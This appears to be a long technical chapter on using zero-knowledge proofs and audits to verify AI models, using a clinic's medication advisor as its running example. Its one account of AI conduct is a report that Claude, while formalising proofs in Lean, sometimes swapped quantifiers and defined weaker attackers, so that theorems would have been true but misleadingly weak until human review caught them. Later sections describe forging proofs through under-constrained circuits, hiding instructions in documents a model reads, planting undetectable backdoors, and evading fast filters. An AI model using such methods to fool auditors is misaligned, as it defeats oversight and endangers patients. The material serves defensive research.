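Replaying parts of the training run takes much less computation. In proof-of-learning, the company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the data it used between them. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Replaying 10 of 1,000 intervals takes 1% of the original computation. But the verifier needs access to the weights and the data.

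Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. Repeated training runs on GPUs gave slightly different weights, so the verifier had to accept small deviations. Within two years, other researchers, and then a team that included Jia, showed that a cheater could use this tolerance to forge a training record with less work than real training. Deterministic software removes the need for a tolerance but may not rule out every forgery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) still lists detecting data and code designed to fool partial replays as an open problem.

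An auditor can instead repeat the whole training run. This is called optimistic verification because the company's result stands unless someone disputes it. If the auditor gets different final weights, the two sides compare checkpoints to narrow the dispute to a single step, which a referee repeats, as in disputes over replies. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh made such comparisons exact across different types of GPU. In their method, the trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that the auditor might otherwise make differently.

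Rerunning the full training takes about as much computation as the original run, and the auditor sees the weights and data. A rerun may be reasonable for a small medical model, but training a model like Llama 3.1 405B costs an estimated $60 million to $120 million.

*zkLLMPoT* audits only the finished checkpoint, which avoids the computation needed to prove training. The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range. The measure can be the model's average loss, the difference in loss between two groups of texts, or a score on requests the model should refuse. The company then commits to the weights, the auditor reveals the test texts, and the company proves the model's score. A very low loss on a particular text can suggest, but doesn't prove, that the text was in the training data.

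The number of training steps doesn't affect the proving time. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of each operation on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. For the models in the table, an audit with 9,500 texts of this length would take 4.5 to 6.5 days if the company generated the proofs one at a time on the same GPU.

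An audit of the checkpoint can miss damage that its test does not measure. *zkLLMPoT* cites experiments in which further training on specialised texts lowered the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical text would see the improvement but not the decline in general ability.

### Whether the training data were good

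Even a proof of every training step doesn't show that the training data were sound, and the company chooses the data. It can prove the training run just as easily if the data contain wrong dosages, leave out older patients or include examples that plant a backdoor.

A commitment to the data allows the company to prove later that a certain document is in the dataset without revealing the rest. If trusted hospitals signed their records, the company could also prove where every training example came from, but not that the examples are accurate.

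The same gap affects proofs of privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can influence a model. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing a record can make a result at most 2.7 times more likely. The usual training method limits each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise.

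Confidential-DPproof lets a company prove that it followed this method. The proof is interactive, so the auditor has to stay online for all 100 hours. The formula protects a single record, but a person may appear in several. For someone with ten records, the limit rises from e to e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Luck and colleagues found that a company can exploit this while holding a valid certificate.

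They suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key, so that the company could prove that no key appears twice. They leave an efficient version, and a proof that it stops other kinds of manipulation, to future work. The scheme would also need a reliable way to give each person only one key.

### Proving training compute to other states

Governments may also want to know how much computing power a company used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10^25. Regulators rely on companies to report these figures. States that agreed to limit training would probably want stronger evidence from each other.

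In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to provide it:

1. Before training, the company commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate values at every step.
3. Devices on the network cables, installed by the auditor, record hashes of the data that passes between servers.
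4. The auditor picks steps at random. The company repeats them from saved weights and proves that a random selection of the operations is correct and matches both sets of hashes.

Without the network devices, a company could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The proof covers the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, so the company doesn't have to train a whole-number version of the model. The company can also keep the architecture secret.

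Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the arithmetic repeatable. Storing the weights from the last 100 training steps of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 81 TB, which is cheap by comparison. The estimate doesn't include the cost of generating the proofs. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months.

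Earlier assessments were much less optimistic. Yonadav Shavit thought zero-knowledge methods couldn't handle long training runs of models with billions of parameters, and Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept these judgements for existing systems. Their much lower figure depends on checking random samples instead of proving the whole run, and they list 13 open problems. Their design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, such as Llama 4 Maverick, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Both are increasingly important for the most capable models.

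Checking a random sample of training steps works better for verifying claims about total compute than claims about which data was used. If a company faked 10% of its training steps, 44 random checks would find at least one with 99% probability, assuming that checking a faked step always exposes it. But if it used forbidden data in 100 of a million steps, 300 checks would have only about a 3% chance of finding one.

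Undeclared training is the harder problem for an agreement. Even a perfect proof that a declared run used fewer than 10^25 operations doesn't rule out a second run elsewhere by the company or its government. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checks on declared computing from checks that no other large-scale computing took place. The second kind requires inspectors to account for the use of all known data centres and to look for hidden ones.

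For this, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in AI chips, network devices, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They believe states could eventually verify an agreement with confidence. Until researchers make substantial progress, however, a determined state could probably get around the technical measures. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

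States would also have to choose a rule that addresses the danger they are worried about. Baker and colleagues note that reliably verifying that a company stayed below a compute limit doesn't show whether the limit was the right one. A model trained with less compute than the limit allows could still be dangerous if better methods or data made it more capable.

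## Checking the proof software itself

The soundness error of 2^-100 applies to the protocol as described on paper. The clinic relies on software, which can differ from that description. The circuit may be missing an equation, the hash may be a poor substitute for a verifier's random choices, the program that the company proves it ran may have a bug, or the verifier may skip a check. Even a very rare bug matters, because a dishonest company can search for an input that triggers it.

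### Missing equations

A circuit is a list of equations, also called constraints. Suppose it has to ensure that a number v is between 0 and 7, with arithmetic modulo 101. The prover supplies three more numbers, b₀, b₁ and b₂, and the circuit requires:

1. b₀ × (b₀ − 1) = 0
2. b₁ × (b₁ − 1) = 0
3. b₂ × (b₂ − 1) = 0
4. v = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂

The first three equations force each number to be 0 or 1, so v is a three-digit binary number. For v = 5, the prover supplies 1, 0 and 1. If a programmer forgets the third equation, every value from 0 to 100 passes. For example, a prover who wants v = 50 can supply 0, 1 and 12, because 2 + 4 × 12 = 50.

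In a model, v might be the remainder r from a rounding step. Without a range check on r in the earlier example, 68,864 = 256q + r, the company could claim that q is 1,000 instead of 269. The next layer would then receive 3.9 instead of 1.05. The proof would still be valid, because the cryptography guarantees only that the listed equations hold.

Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained. An over-constrained circuit rejects some honest computations, which users soon notice. Ordinary tests don't reveal a missing equation, because an honest prover always sets b₂ to 0 or 1. Testers have to act as dishonest provers and look for a second solution. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives an example in which a computation on 3 and 1 should give 4, but 7 also satisfies the constraints. Its tool, ZEBRA, narrows down the possible values until it finds multiple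 solutions like these.

Such bugs occur in widely used software. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) reports eleven bugs in three of six tested virtual machines that produce proofs that programs ran correctly. The testing tool combines two equivalent programs into one with a known output, then injects faults while the combined program runs. One of the bugs was in RISC Zero, which auditors had already examined, and it earned a $50,000 bounty.

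Making a complete proof for each attempted forgery would take minutes. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool whose first step takes microseconds. The tool changes a value in the record of a run and checks whether the nearby equations still hold. It then makes a full proof for each suspicious case and reports a missing constraint only if the machine's unmodified verifier accepts that proof. The tool missed 12 known bugs that involve several components at once.

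A compiler can also turn a correct program into a faulty circuit. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests compilers for circuit languages by combining parts of two runs into a false witness. The method exposed one bug in the Corset compiler that discarded complex constraints and another that left out constraints needed after a return statement.

Developers can't rely solely on security tools for zero-knowledge proofs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these tools, reports that they find some missing constraints in small pieces of code but do worse on whole projects. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of tests, mostly covers isolated parts of a system.

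### Removing checks safely

Developers also want to remove constraints, because smaller circuits are usually faster to prove. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) showed how to do this without letting false witnesses through. The team worked on circuits from ezkl and zkml, two compilers for machine-learning models. Both build a circuit from ready-made blocks, each with all the checks it would need on its own. If one block requires a number to be between 0 and 100 and the next requires it to be between 0 and 50, the first check is unnecessary.

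Testing each check separately isn't enough. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that both x and y are between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because the other one and the equation imply it. But if a developer removes both, x = −5 and y = 15 will pass.

The tool by Xue and colleagues therefore records which constraints establish each fact. It considers one check at a time and removes it only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, without circular reasoning. On average, it removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%, but the results vary widely:

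| Model | Compiler | Constraints removed | Original proving time | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, a one-layer transformer | ezkl | 24.9% | 80 minutes | 72.8% |
| LSTM, an older kind of language model | zkml | 48.7% | 30 seconds | 43.7% |
| MobileNet-v2, an image classifier | ezkl | 22.8% | 2.7 hours | 4.1% |

These provers arrange the witness in a table, and their running time depends on the number of columns and distinct lookups. Removing constraints saves much time only if it eliminates a whole column or lookup, which happened far more often for BERT-tiny than for MobileNet-v2.

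Xue and colleagues also wrote their soundness argument in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For each reduced circuit, Rocq confirms that every witness the circuit accepts also satisfies the removed checks. The reduced circuit is therefore as safe as the original, but it also lacks any equation the original lacked. Xue and colleagues found that circomlib-ml, a public library of machine-learning circuits, omits checks needed for soundness, and they had to add some before using it in their experiments.

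### When a circuit can compute the hash

Most SNARKs use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes. Programmers can get it wrong by leaving part of the statement or an earlier message out of the hash. In 2023 Quang Dao, Jim Miller, Opal Wright and Paul Grubbs surveyed open-source software and found 36 implementations with weak versions of the transform, across 12 proof systems. Developers can prevent this mistake by using a shared component that adds every message to the hash automatically.

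A theoretical problem remains even if the code hashes everything. The usual security proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, but a real hash function is a public program that a circuit can also compute. Cryptographers had known for about two decades that this difference could make the transform unsound, but their examples were protocols designed to fail.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov proved that the problem also affects a standard protocol, which combines GKR with a commitment to the secret data. For every choice of hash function, they constructed a circuit that lets a prover give a proof of a false output that the verifier accepts. They also showed that, for any circuit and any desired output, another circuit computes the same function but lets the prover give an accepted proof of that output. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a circuit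 is safe just by testing what it computes.

The attack works because GKR's verifier compares the claimed output with the real one at a single random point. If the circuit itself can compute the hash that determines this point, it can produce an output that differs from the claim but agrees with it there. The attack has three conditions:

- The prover gets its challenges from a hash, not from a live verifier.
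- The circuit is deep enough to compute that hash.
- The attacker can choose the circuit, knowing which hash function the system uses. Khovratovich and colleagues also have versions in which the circuit doesn't depend on the hash function, but these need a very deep circuit or additional assumptions.

Designers can block the attack by limiting the depth of circuits or by choosing a hash that the permitted circuits cannot compute. But this conflicts with recursion, because a circuit that checks another proof has to compute that proof's hashes. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed an extended version of Fiat–Shamir meant to resist a broad family of such attacks.

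The clinic can reduce the risk by requiring a standard, published architecture and having someone other than the company compile it. The company still chooses the weights, but has much less freedom to build the attack into the circuit. The clinic could also avoid the problem entirely by sending its own random challenges, but it would have to stay online while the company makes the proof, and the result wouldn't convince anyone else.

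### A valid proof from a faulty program

A company can also correctly prove that it ran a program with a bug. In spring 2026, Google's Quantum AI group announced an improved method that would let a future quantum computer break elliptic-curve cryptography in as little as nine minutes. Google kept the method secret and published zero-knowledge proofs of what it could do. The secret input to Google's program was a list of quantum operations. The program simulated them on 9,024 random inputs, checked the results and counted the resources needed. SP1, a virtual machine made by Succinct Labs, then proved that the program had run correctly.

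Two weeks later, in April, a security company published a forged proof that beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives these figures:

| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates, a costly type of operation | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

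The forged design really used about 6 million Toffoli gates, but Google's program failed to count them. The proof passed Google's original verification code.

The fault lay in Google's program, not in SP1, which correctly proved that the program had run and output these numbers. The program skipped some safety checks on its secret input, presumably because each check makes the proof take more computation. A specially prepared input could therefore make it miscount. It also accepted operations that a quantum computer can't carry out. Trail of Bits found the bugs by studying the source code and compiled program that Google had published. Google has since fixed the program, and the bugs don't affect its scientific claims.

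The forgery was hard to recognise because the input was secret. An expert who saw the list of operations could have rejected it, but nobody can tell from the proof alone whether the proof came from a real improvement or a bug.

The auditor's grading program could have the same weakness. If it mishandles unusual answers, a company could train a model to give such answers and then prove an excellent score. The auditor should treat every value the company supplies as if an attacker had chosen it, and keep the safety checks even if they slow down the proof. When someone fixes a bug, customers also have to replace the verification key, a short code that identifies the program, or they will keep accepting forged proofs.

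### FlashProve's two verifiers

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq, to state and prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped build the system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wanted machine-checked guarantees because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

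The software includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow and serves as a reference. The other is written in C++ for everyday use. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof.

This agreement is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the C++ code is correct. A dishonest company would look for a false proof that only the C++ verifier accepts, and a test set may not contain one. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) describes this as a common problem, because many tools verify a model of a system but not the system itself. Comparing the model and the system on the same inputs is a workaround. The clinic could add some protection by also running the Lean verifier on its most important replies and on a random share of the rest.

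No part of FlashProve's prover has been formally verified. This is a greater risk to the company than to the clinic, because a sound verifier rejects false proofs no matter what produced them. The zero-knowledge theorem, however, applies only if the prover hides its secret values as the protocol requires, so a bug in the prover could leak the company's weights.

The developers warn that the paper, formal model and running code may not match, and Lean can't rule this out. It can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the intended system. People have to compare the definitions with the intended system by reading, and the developers provide an interactive tool to help them.

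*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* shows how easily definitions can go wrong. In it, Dalal, whom Anthropic also lists among FlashProve's developers, used Claude to translate about 30 pages of arguments for another system, VEIL, into Lean. The work uncovered an error in the VEIL paper, which claimed that one protocol hid its secrets perfectly from an honest verifier when it hid them only almost perfectly.

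Claude wrote most of the proofs on its own, and Lean rejected any that were wrong. The definitions and theorem statements needed dozens of rounds of human review. Claude sometimes changed the meaning of a claim by swapping "for every" and "there exists". It also defined dishonest provers that had less information than a real attacker would have, so a theorem about them would have been true but too weak. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and leave only the proofs to the AI. Even so, the whole job took only one to two times as long as writing the paper, while such translations often take experts ten times as long.

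### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean's guarantees depend on its kernel, the part that checks each proof. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on bugs that made the kernel unsound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a proof with all of them.

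One of the new kernels, con-leche, has its own machine-checked proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but the compiler that builds it could still have a bug. The developers also made a version in a different language, Rust, because the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. Extra kernels don't help with a wrong definition, though, because they would all accept the same theorem.

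It is also becoming feasible to prove properties of the code that customers run. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code, the instructions the processor carries out, so they don't depend on the compiler that produced it. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which define the security properties and the behaviour of the processor.

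A similar proof for FlashProve's C++ verifier would remove the need to compare it with the Lean verifier. The proof would have to cover all the C++ verifier's arithmetic and hashing, and someone would still have to check that the definitions match the paper.

### Questions for a buyer

Before relying on a proof system, the clinic or its auditor should ask:

1. Who has looked for missing constraints? Did they examine the complete circuit that the company uses, including the compiler's output and any later changes to make it faster, and did they try to make the real verifier accept false witnesses?
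2. Do the hashes cover the whole statement and every earlier message?
3. Who chooses the circuit, and could it compute the hash that produces the challenges?
4. Is the source code of the proved program public, and does the program check all the secret data it receives? Can outsiders build it themselves and get the same verification key?
5. Which properties have a machine-checked proof, and do they apply to the protocol, a reference program or the code that customers run? Who compared the definitions with the paper?
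6. Is there a second verifier from an independent team? If the two disagree, the clinic should reject the proof until someone finds out why.
7. How much of the claimed security depends on unproved assumptions, and what soundness error remains if an optimistic one turns out to be false?
8. What happens when someone finds a bug? The company should offer rewards for reports, tell customers quickly and withdraw old verification keys. It should also keep enough data to make new proofs for earlier replies, because a proof that passed a faulty verifier may be worthless.

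## What a valid proof leaves open about the model's behaviour

Suppose the clinic has a reply about one patient's medication and an exact proof of the whole computation. The commitment matches the auditor's report, the circuit has no missing equations, and two independent verifiers accept the proof. The clinic then knows that the audited model produced this reply from the patient's record.

The clinic still doesn't know whether the advice is dangerous. Based on the spring audit, dangerous advice is unlikely for an ordinary record, but the audit's estimate doesn't apply if someone wrote part of the record to mislead the model or if the developer built the model to fail on certain records.

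### Inputs designed to fool the model

An attacker can often find an adversarial example without seeing the weights. Take the tiny model from the discussion of robustness certificates, which computes a score from two measurements and predicts "high risk" if the score is positive. For measurements of 3 and 1, the score is 2. An attacker who wants a different prediction can send the model two slightly changed inputs:

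- With 3.1 and 1, the score is still 2, so the first measurement makes no difference here.
- With 3 and 1.1, the score is 2.2, so the second measurement adds 2 points per unit.

Lowering the second measurement from 1 to −0.1 should therefore reduce the score to −0.2, and it does. A real model has thousands of inputs, so the attacker needs many more queries and must take small steps, but the method is the same.

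The proof for the last query is valid because the model does compute −0.2. Proofs even help the attacker a little, because they confirm that all the answers came from the same weights, and exact arithmetic means that an input that works once will work again.

An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that a language model reads. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) mentions such attacks on AI agents, which browse web pages and use other software on a person's behalf. In the clinic's case, a referral letter could contain a line telling the model to leave out a warning. The letter is part of the input x, so the relation A(W, x) = y still holds.

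Current models are not reliably robust to such attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to images, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. That version is at least clearly defined. For example, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and succeeds if the model gives the wrong label.

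Language models have no such definition, because any text could be an attack and people disagree about which replies are harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the replies, but some judges count every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. Automated searches for attacks work less well on text than on images, and human experts still find many of the best attacks. A model that withstands an automated attack may still fail against a person.

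Rando and colleagues conclude that it has become hard to tell whether defences are improving. One of their complaints is that companies update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment. Commitments and proofs of inference would solve that problem, because researchers could show that they had attacked the same model.

### Open models and hidden models

In a January 2024 essay, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a dilemma for systems that rely on an AI model's decisions. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model and have to trust its owner, but an attacker can download an open one, search for an input that fools it, and use that input on the real system. Buterin considered hiding the weights and using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the hidden model ran correctly. He noted, however, that attackers can work without the weights, and that secrecy makes it easier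 for whoever controls the training data to corrupt the model.

Hiding the weights makes attacks harder. With an open model, an attacker can make millions of attempts in private and calculate directly which changes to the input have the most effect. A company with a hidden model can limit queries, check them for suspicious patterns, and return the final answer without the scores.

None of this stops an attacker who prepares an input on their own model, without querying the hidden one, and then sends it to the hidden model. This can work because inputs that fool one model often fool others. Researchers first noticed this with image classifiers, and later with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a language model's safeguards.

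Gluch and colleagues proved a theorem about when such attacks must exist. It covers classification tasks that a developer can learn with a modest amount of computing. For a large computing budget S, at least one of these statements is true:

1. An attacker with a budget of about S can fool every defender whose budget is well below √S, without seeing the defender's model.
2. A defender with a budget of about S can publish its model and still withstand every attacker whose budget is well below √S.

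If S is a trillion steps, √S is a million. Hiding the model doesn't protect the weaker defender in the first case, and the stronger defender doesn't need to hide it in the second. To withstand an attack, the defender must either answer most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

The theorem holds for every task of this kind, not just for specially constructed ones, but it doesn't show what happens when the attacker and the defender have similar budgets, so secrecy could still make a difference there. The guarantees are also numerically weak. With one choice of constants, the attack makes at least 10% of the defender's answers wrong, while the share of flagged inputs changes by at most one percentage point. The corresponding defence may allow errors on up to 25% of the attacker's inputs, far too many for medical advice.

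The result doesn't carry over fully to tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text. For budgets slightly closer together than S and √S, Gluch and colleagues constructed a task for which neither statement is true. The defender can still win by doing extra computation after the input arrives. The task is artificial and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions. But experiments with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have also found that more computation can improve robustness. The clinic's model might therefore be harder to fool if it reasoned for longer, but the company would then have more tokens to prove, and FlashProve's length limit leaves little room for them.

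### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The company could partly resolve Buterin's dilemma by showing the weights only to the auditor. This would keep the weights from outside attackers, but the company itself might have planted a backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for deciding on loans. The developer secretly sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves it. The bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits.

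Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, a backdoor requires a secret key to use. It can also work with much smaller changes to the input, and a developer can plant one even when the honest training method would have produced a model with no adversarial examples.

How well a backdoor can be hidden depends on what the inspector can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the two levels of access that the 2022 paper defined. A black-box inspector can only send inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box inspector also sees every weight and the training data. A backdoor is undetectable at a given level if no inspector with that access and a feasible amount of computing can tell the backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing.

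Goldwasser and colleagues proved one theorem for each level. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extend the white-box result to larger networks.

| Theorem | Models | Inspector who can't detect the backdoor | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | One who can only send queries | One-way functions exist |
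| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Networks with one hidden layer and random features | One with all the weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | One with all the weights | Finding a certain faint pattern in random data is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | One with all the weights and unlimited computing | Nothing unproved for the hiding; standard cryptographic assumptions for the backdoor's usefulness |

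One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on them, including the commitments in the clinic's proofs. Anyone who trusts those proofs therefore already accepts the assumption behind the black-box theorem, which is that one-way functions exist.

That theorem is the most relevant to a hidden model, since an auditor who doesn't see the weights can only test the model as a black box. Under the assumption, the auditor can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A proof of the model's test score doesn't change this. But the theorem doesn't rule out that someone with the weights could detect the backdoor, so the clinic has good reason to insist that the auditor gets them.

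A sound robustness certificate rules out any backdoor that changes the prediction within the certified distance of the input, which an auditor can't do with queries alone. But for the models the white-box theorem covers, an efficient certifier can't distinguish honest models from backdoored ones. If it regularly approved honest models, it would also falsely approve backdoored ones. A sound, efficient certifier must therefore refuse to certify nearly all honest models at the distances the backdoor uses.

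The white-box theorem also has a consequence for proofs of training. The developer can use exactly the stated procedure and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. In the training relation T(D, r) = W, the random choices r are part of the secret witness, so a developer could choose them to plant a backdoor and still give a valid proof. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this:

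- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
- The developer proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

This wouldn't help against a developer who plants a backdoor through the training data.

The white-box theorem covers only simple networks, far from a modern language model. It also doesn't show that the secret key gives its holder an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues note that for the lattice-based version, anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples without the key, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

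Their own backdoor does give its owner a provable advantage. For any input, the owner can find a very different one to which the model gives almost the same output, while nobody else can feasibly find such a pair. This holds under three conditions: the first layer is random, stays fixed during training and outputs fewer values than it receives; the other layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much; and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because developers train every layer.

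Unlimited computing power doesn't help the inspector much. Honest models of this kind also contain such pairs, so finding one is not evidence of tampering. The tampering isn't perfectly hidden, though. If the first layer reduces n values to m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces 10,000 values to 100, that limit is about 10%.

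The result by Choudhary and colleagues is closer to practice because it covers trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. In tests on a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. The guarantee is relative to a copy of the original model with random noise added, not to the original itself. A customer can therefore detect a reseller's tampering with a published model by comparing the model's fingerprint with the publisher's commitment, but this doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points in these tests, so a customer who knew the original score might notice.

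*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left white-box undetectability an open question for general models. One later method covers language models, but it uses a very strong form of obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this is far too inefficient to use, and even the honest models that the backdoored ones are compared with have to contain obfuscated programs. For an ordinary language model, then, no theorem shows that an auditor with the weights must miss a backdoor, but no known method guarantees finding it.

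### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how a customer could remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands without checking for germs first.

An older idea is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers it. But a developer who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

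The 2024 method avoids asking the model about the suspicious input or its neighbours. Suppose a model predicts a number, such as a risk score, and the true score is close to a linear function of the patient's measurements. To get a prediction for a record x*, the clinic does the following:

1. It picks two random records that lie on a straight line with x*. A special sampling method ensures that each of the two, taken alone, looks like any other random record.
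2. It asks the model about both. Say they are 5 and 8 units away from x* in the same direction, and the model predicts 25 and 31.
3. The prediction rises by 2 per unit, so at x* it should be 25 − 5 × 2 = 15.
4. It repeats this with other random lines and takes the median.

If the developer planted a prediction of 90 at x*, the clinic never sees it. A few of the random records might also trigger the backdoor, but a small number of extreme results has little effect on the median. The clinic needs no access to the weights, so the method would work when the model is hidden and each query comes with a proof. It also needs no new labelled records, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

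The guarantee has three conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average. The clinic can test this with a random sample.
- The true answers must be close to a simple function of a known type. The method has versions for linear functions, for polynomials, and for a class of functions of yes-or-no inputs that includes shallow decision trees.
- The inputs must be evenly distributed over the range of possible values.

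The first condition can be strict, because extending a line magnifies errors. For the basic linear method to be accurate to within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most records, where n is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the final prediction. A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true scores is harmless.

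The method guarantees that the result will be almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the developer supplied, so the developer has very little influence over it. The result could still be wrong for a particular patient.

Real patient records don't meet the third condition, because measurements such as height and weight cluster around typical values and depend on each other. For written medication advice, nobody knows a simple function that gives the right answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can both work for every task and take less effort than training a new model. If a task has no structure, answers for other records provide no information about x*.

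*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a different setting, in which the trigger is random and the defender may inspect the model. When computing power is limited, defence can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. This impossibility result applies to a class as a whole and doesn't show that every model in it has a backdoor that nobody can remove.

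### Filters around the model

Many companies use a prompt filter to reject dangerous requests before the model reads them, and an output filter to check the model's replies. The company could include the output filter in the relation and prove that it ran. The clinic would then know that the filter had approved the reply, but the filter could still have been wrong to approve it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be protected in this way. Its main theorem is that, for at least one language model, harmful requests can be written so that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Roughly, only the model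 has time to work out what the request means.

The theorem is about a purpose-built model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They defend its relevance by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves used one to steal more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum. The theorem is a fair warning to anyone who claims that a fast filter will protect every model, but it is not evidence that a particular filter fails on a particular model.

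It is more realistic to assume that the filter has less computing power than the model, since companies want filters that need much less computing. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would need checking too, and that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model. For the clinic, though, a large filter might be worth running, because running a second model of the same size takes far less computing than a FlashProve proof.

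The main theorem doesn't apply to a larger filter, but two others do. If the model and the attacker coordinate, for example by sharing a secret key, even a filter with far more computing power than the model can't recognise the harmful requests. This again requires a specially built model, which is what a clinic would worry about if it suspected the company of planting a backdoor.

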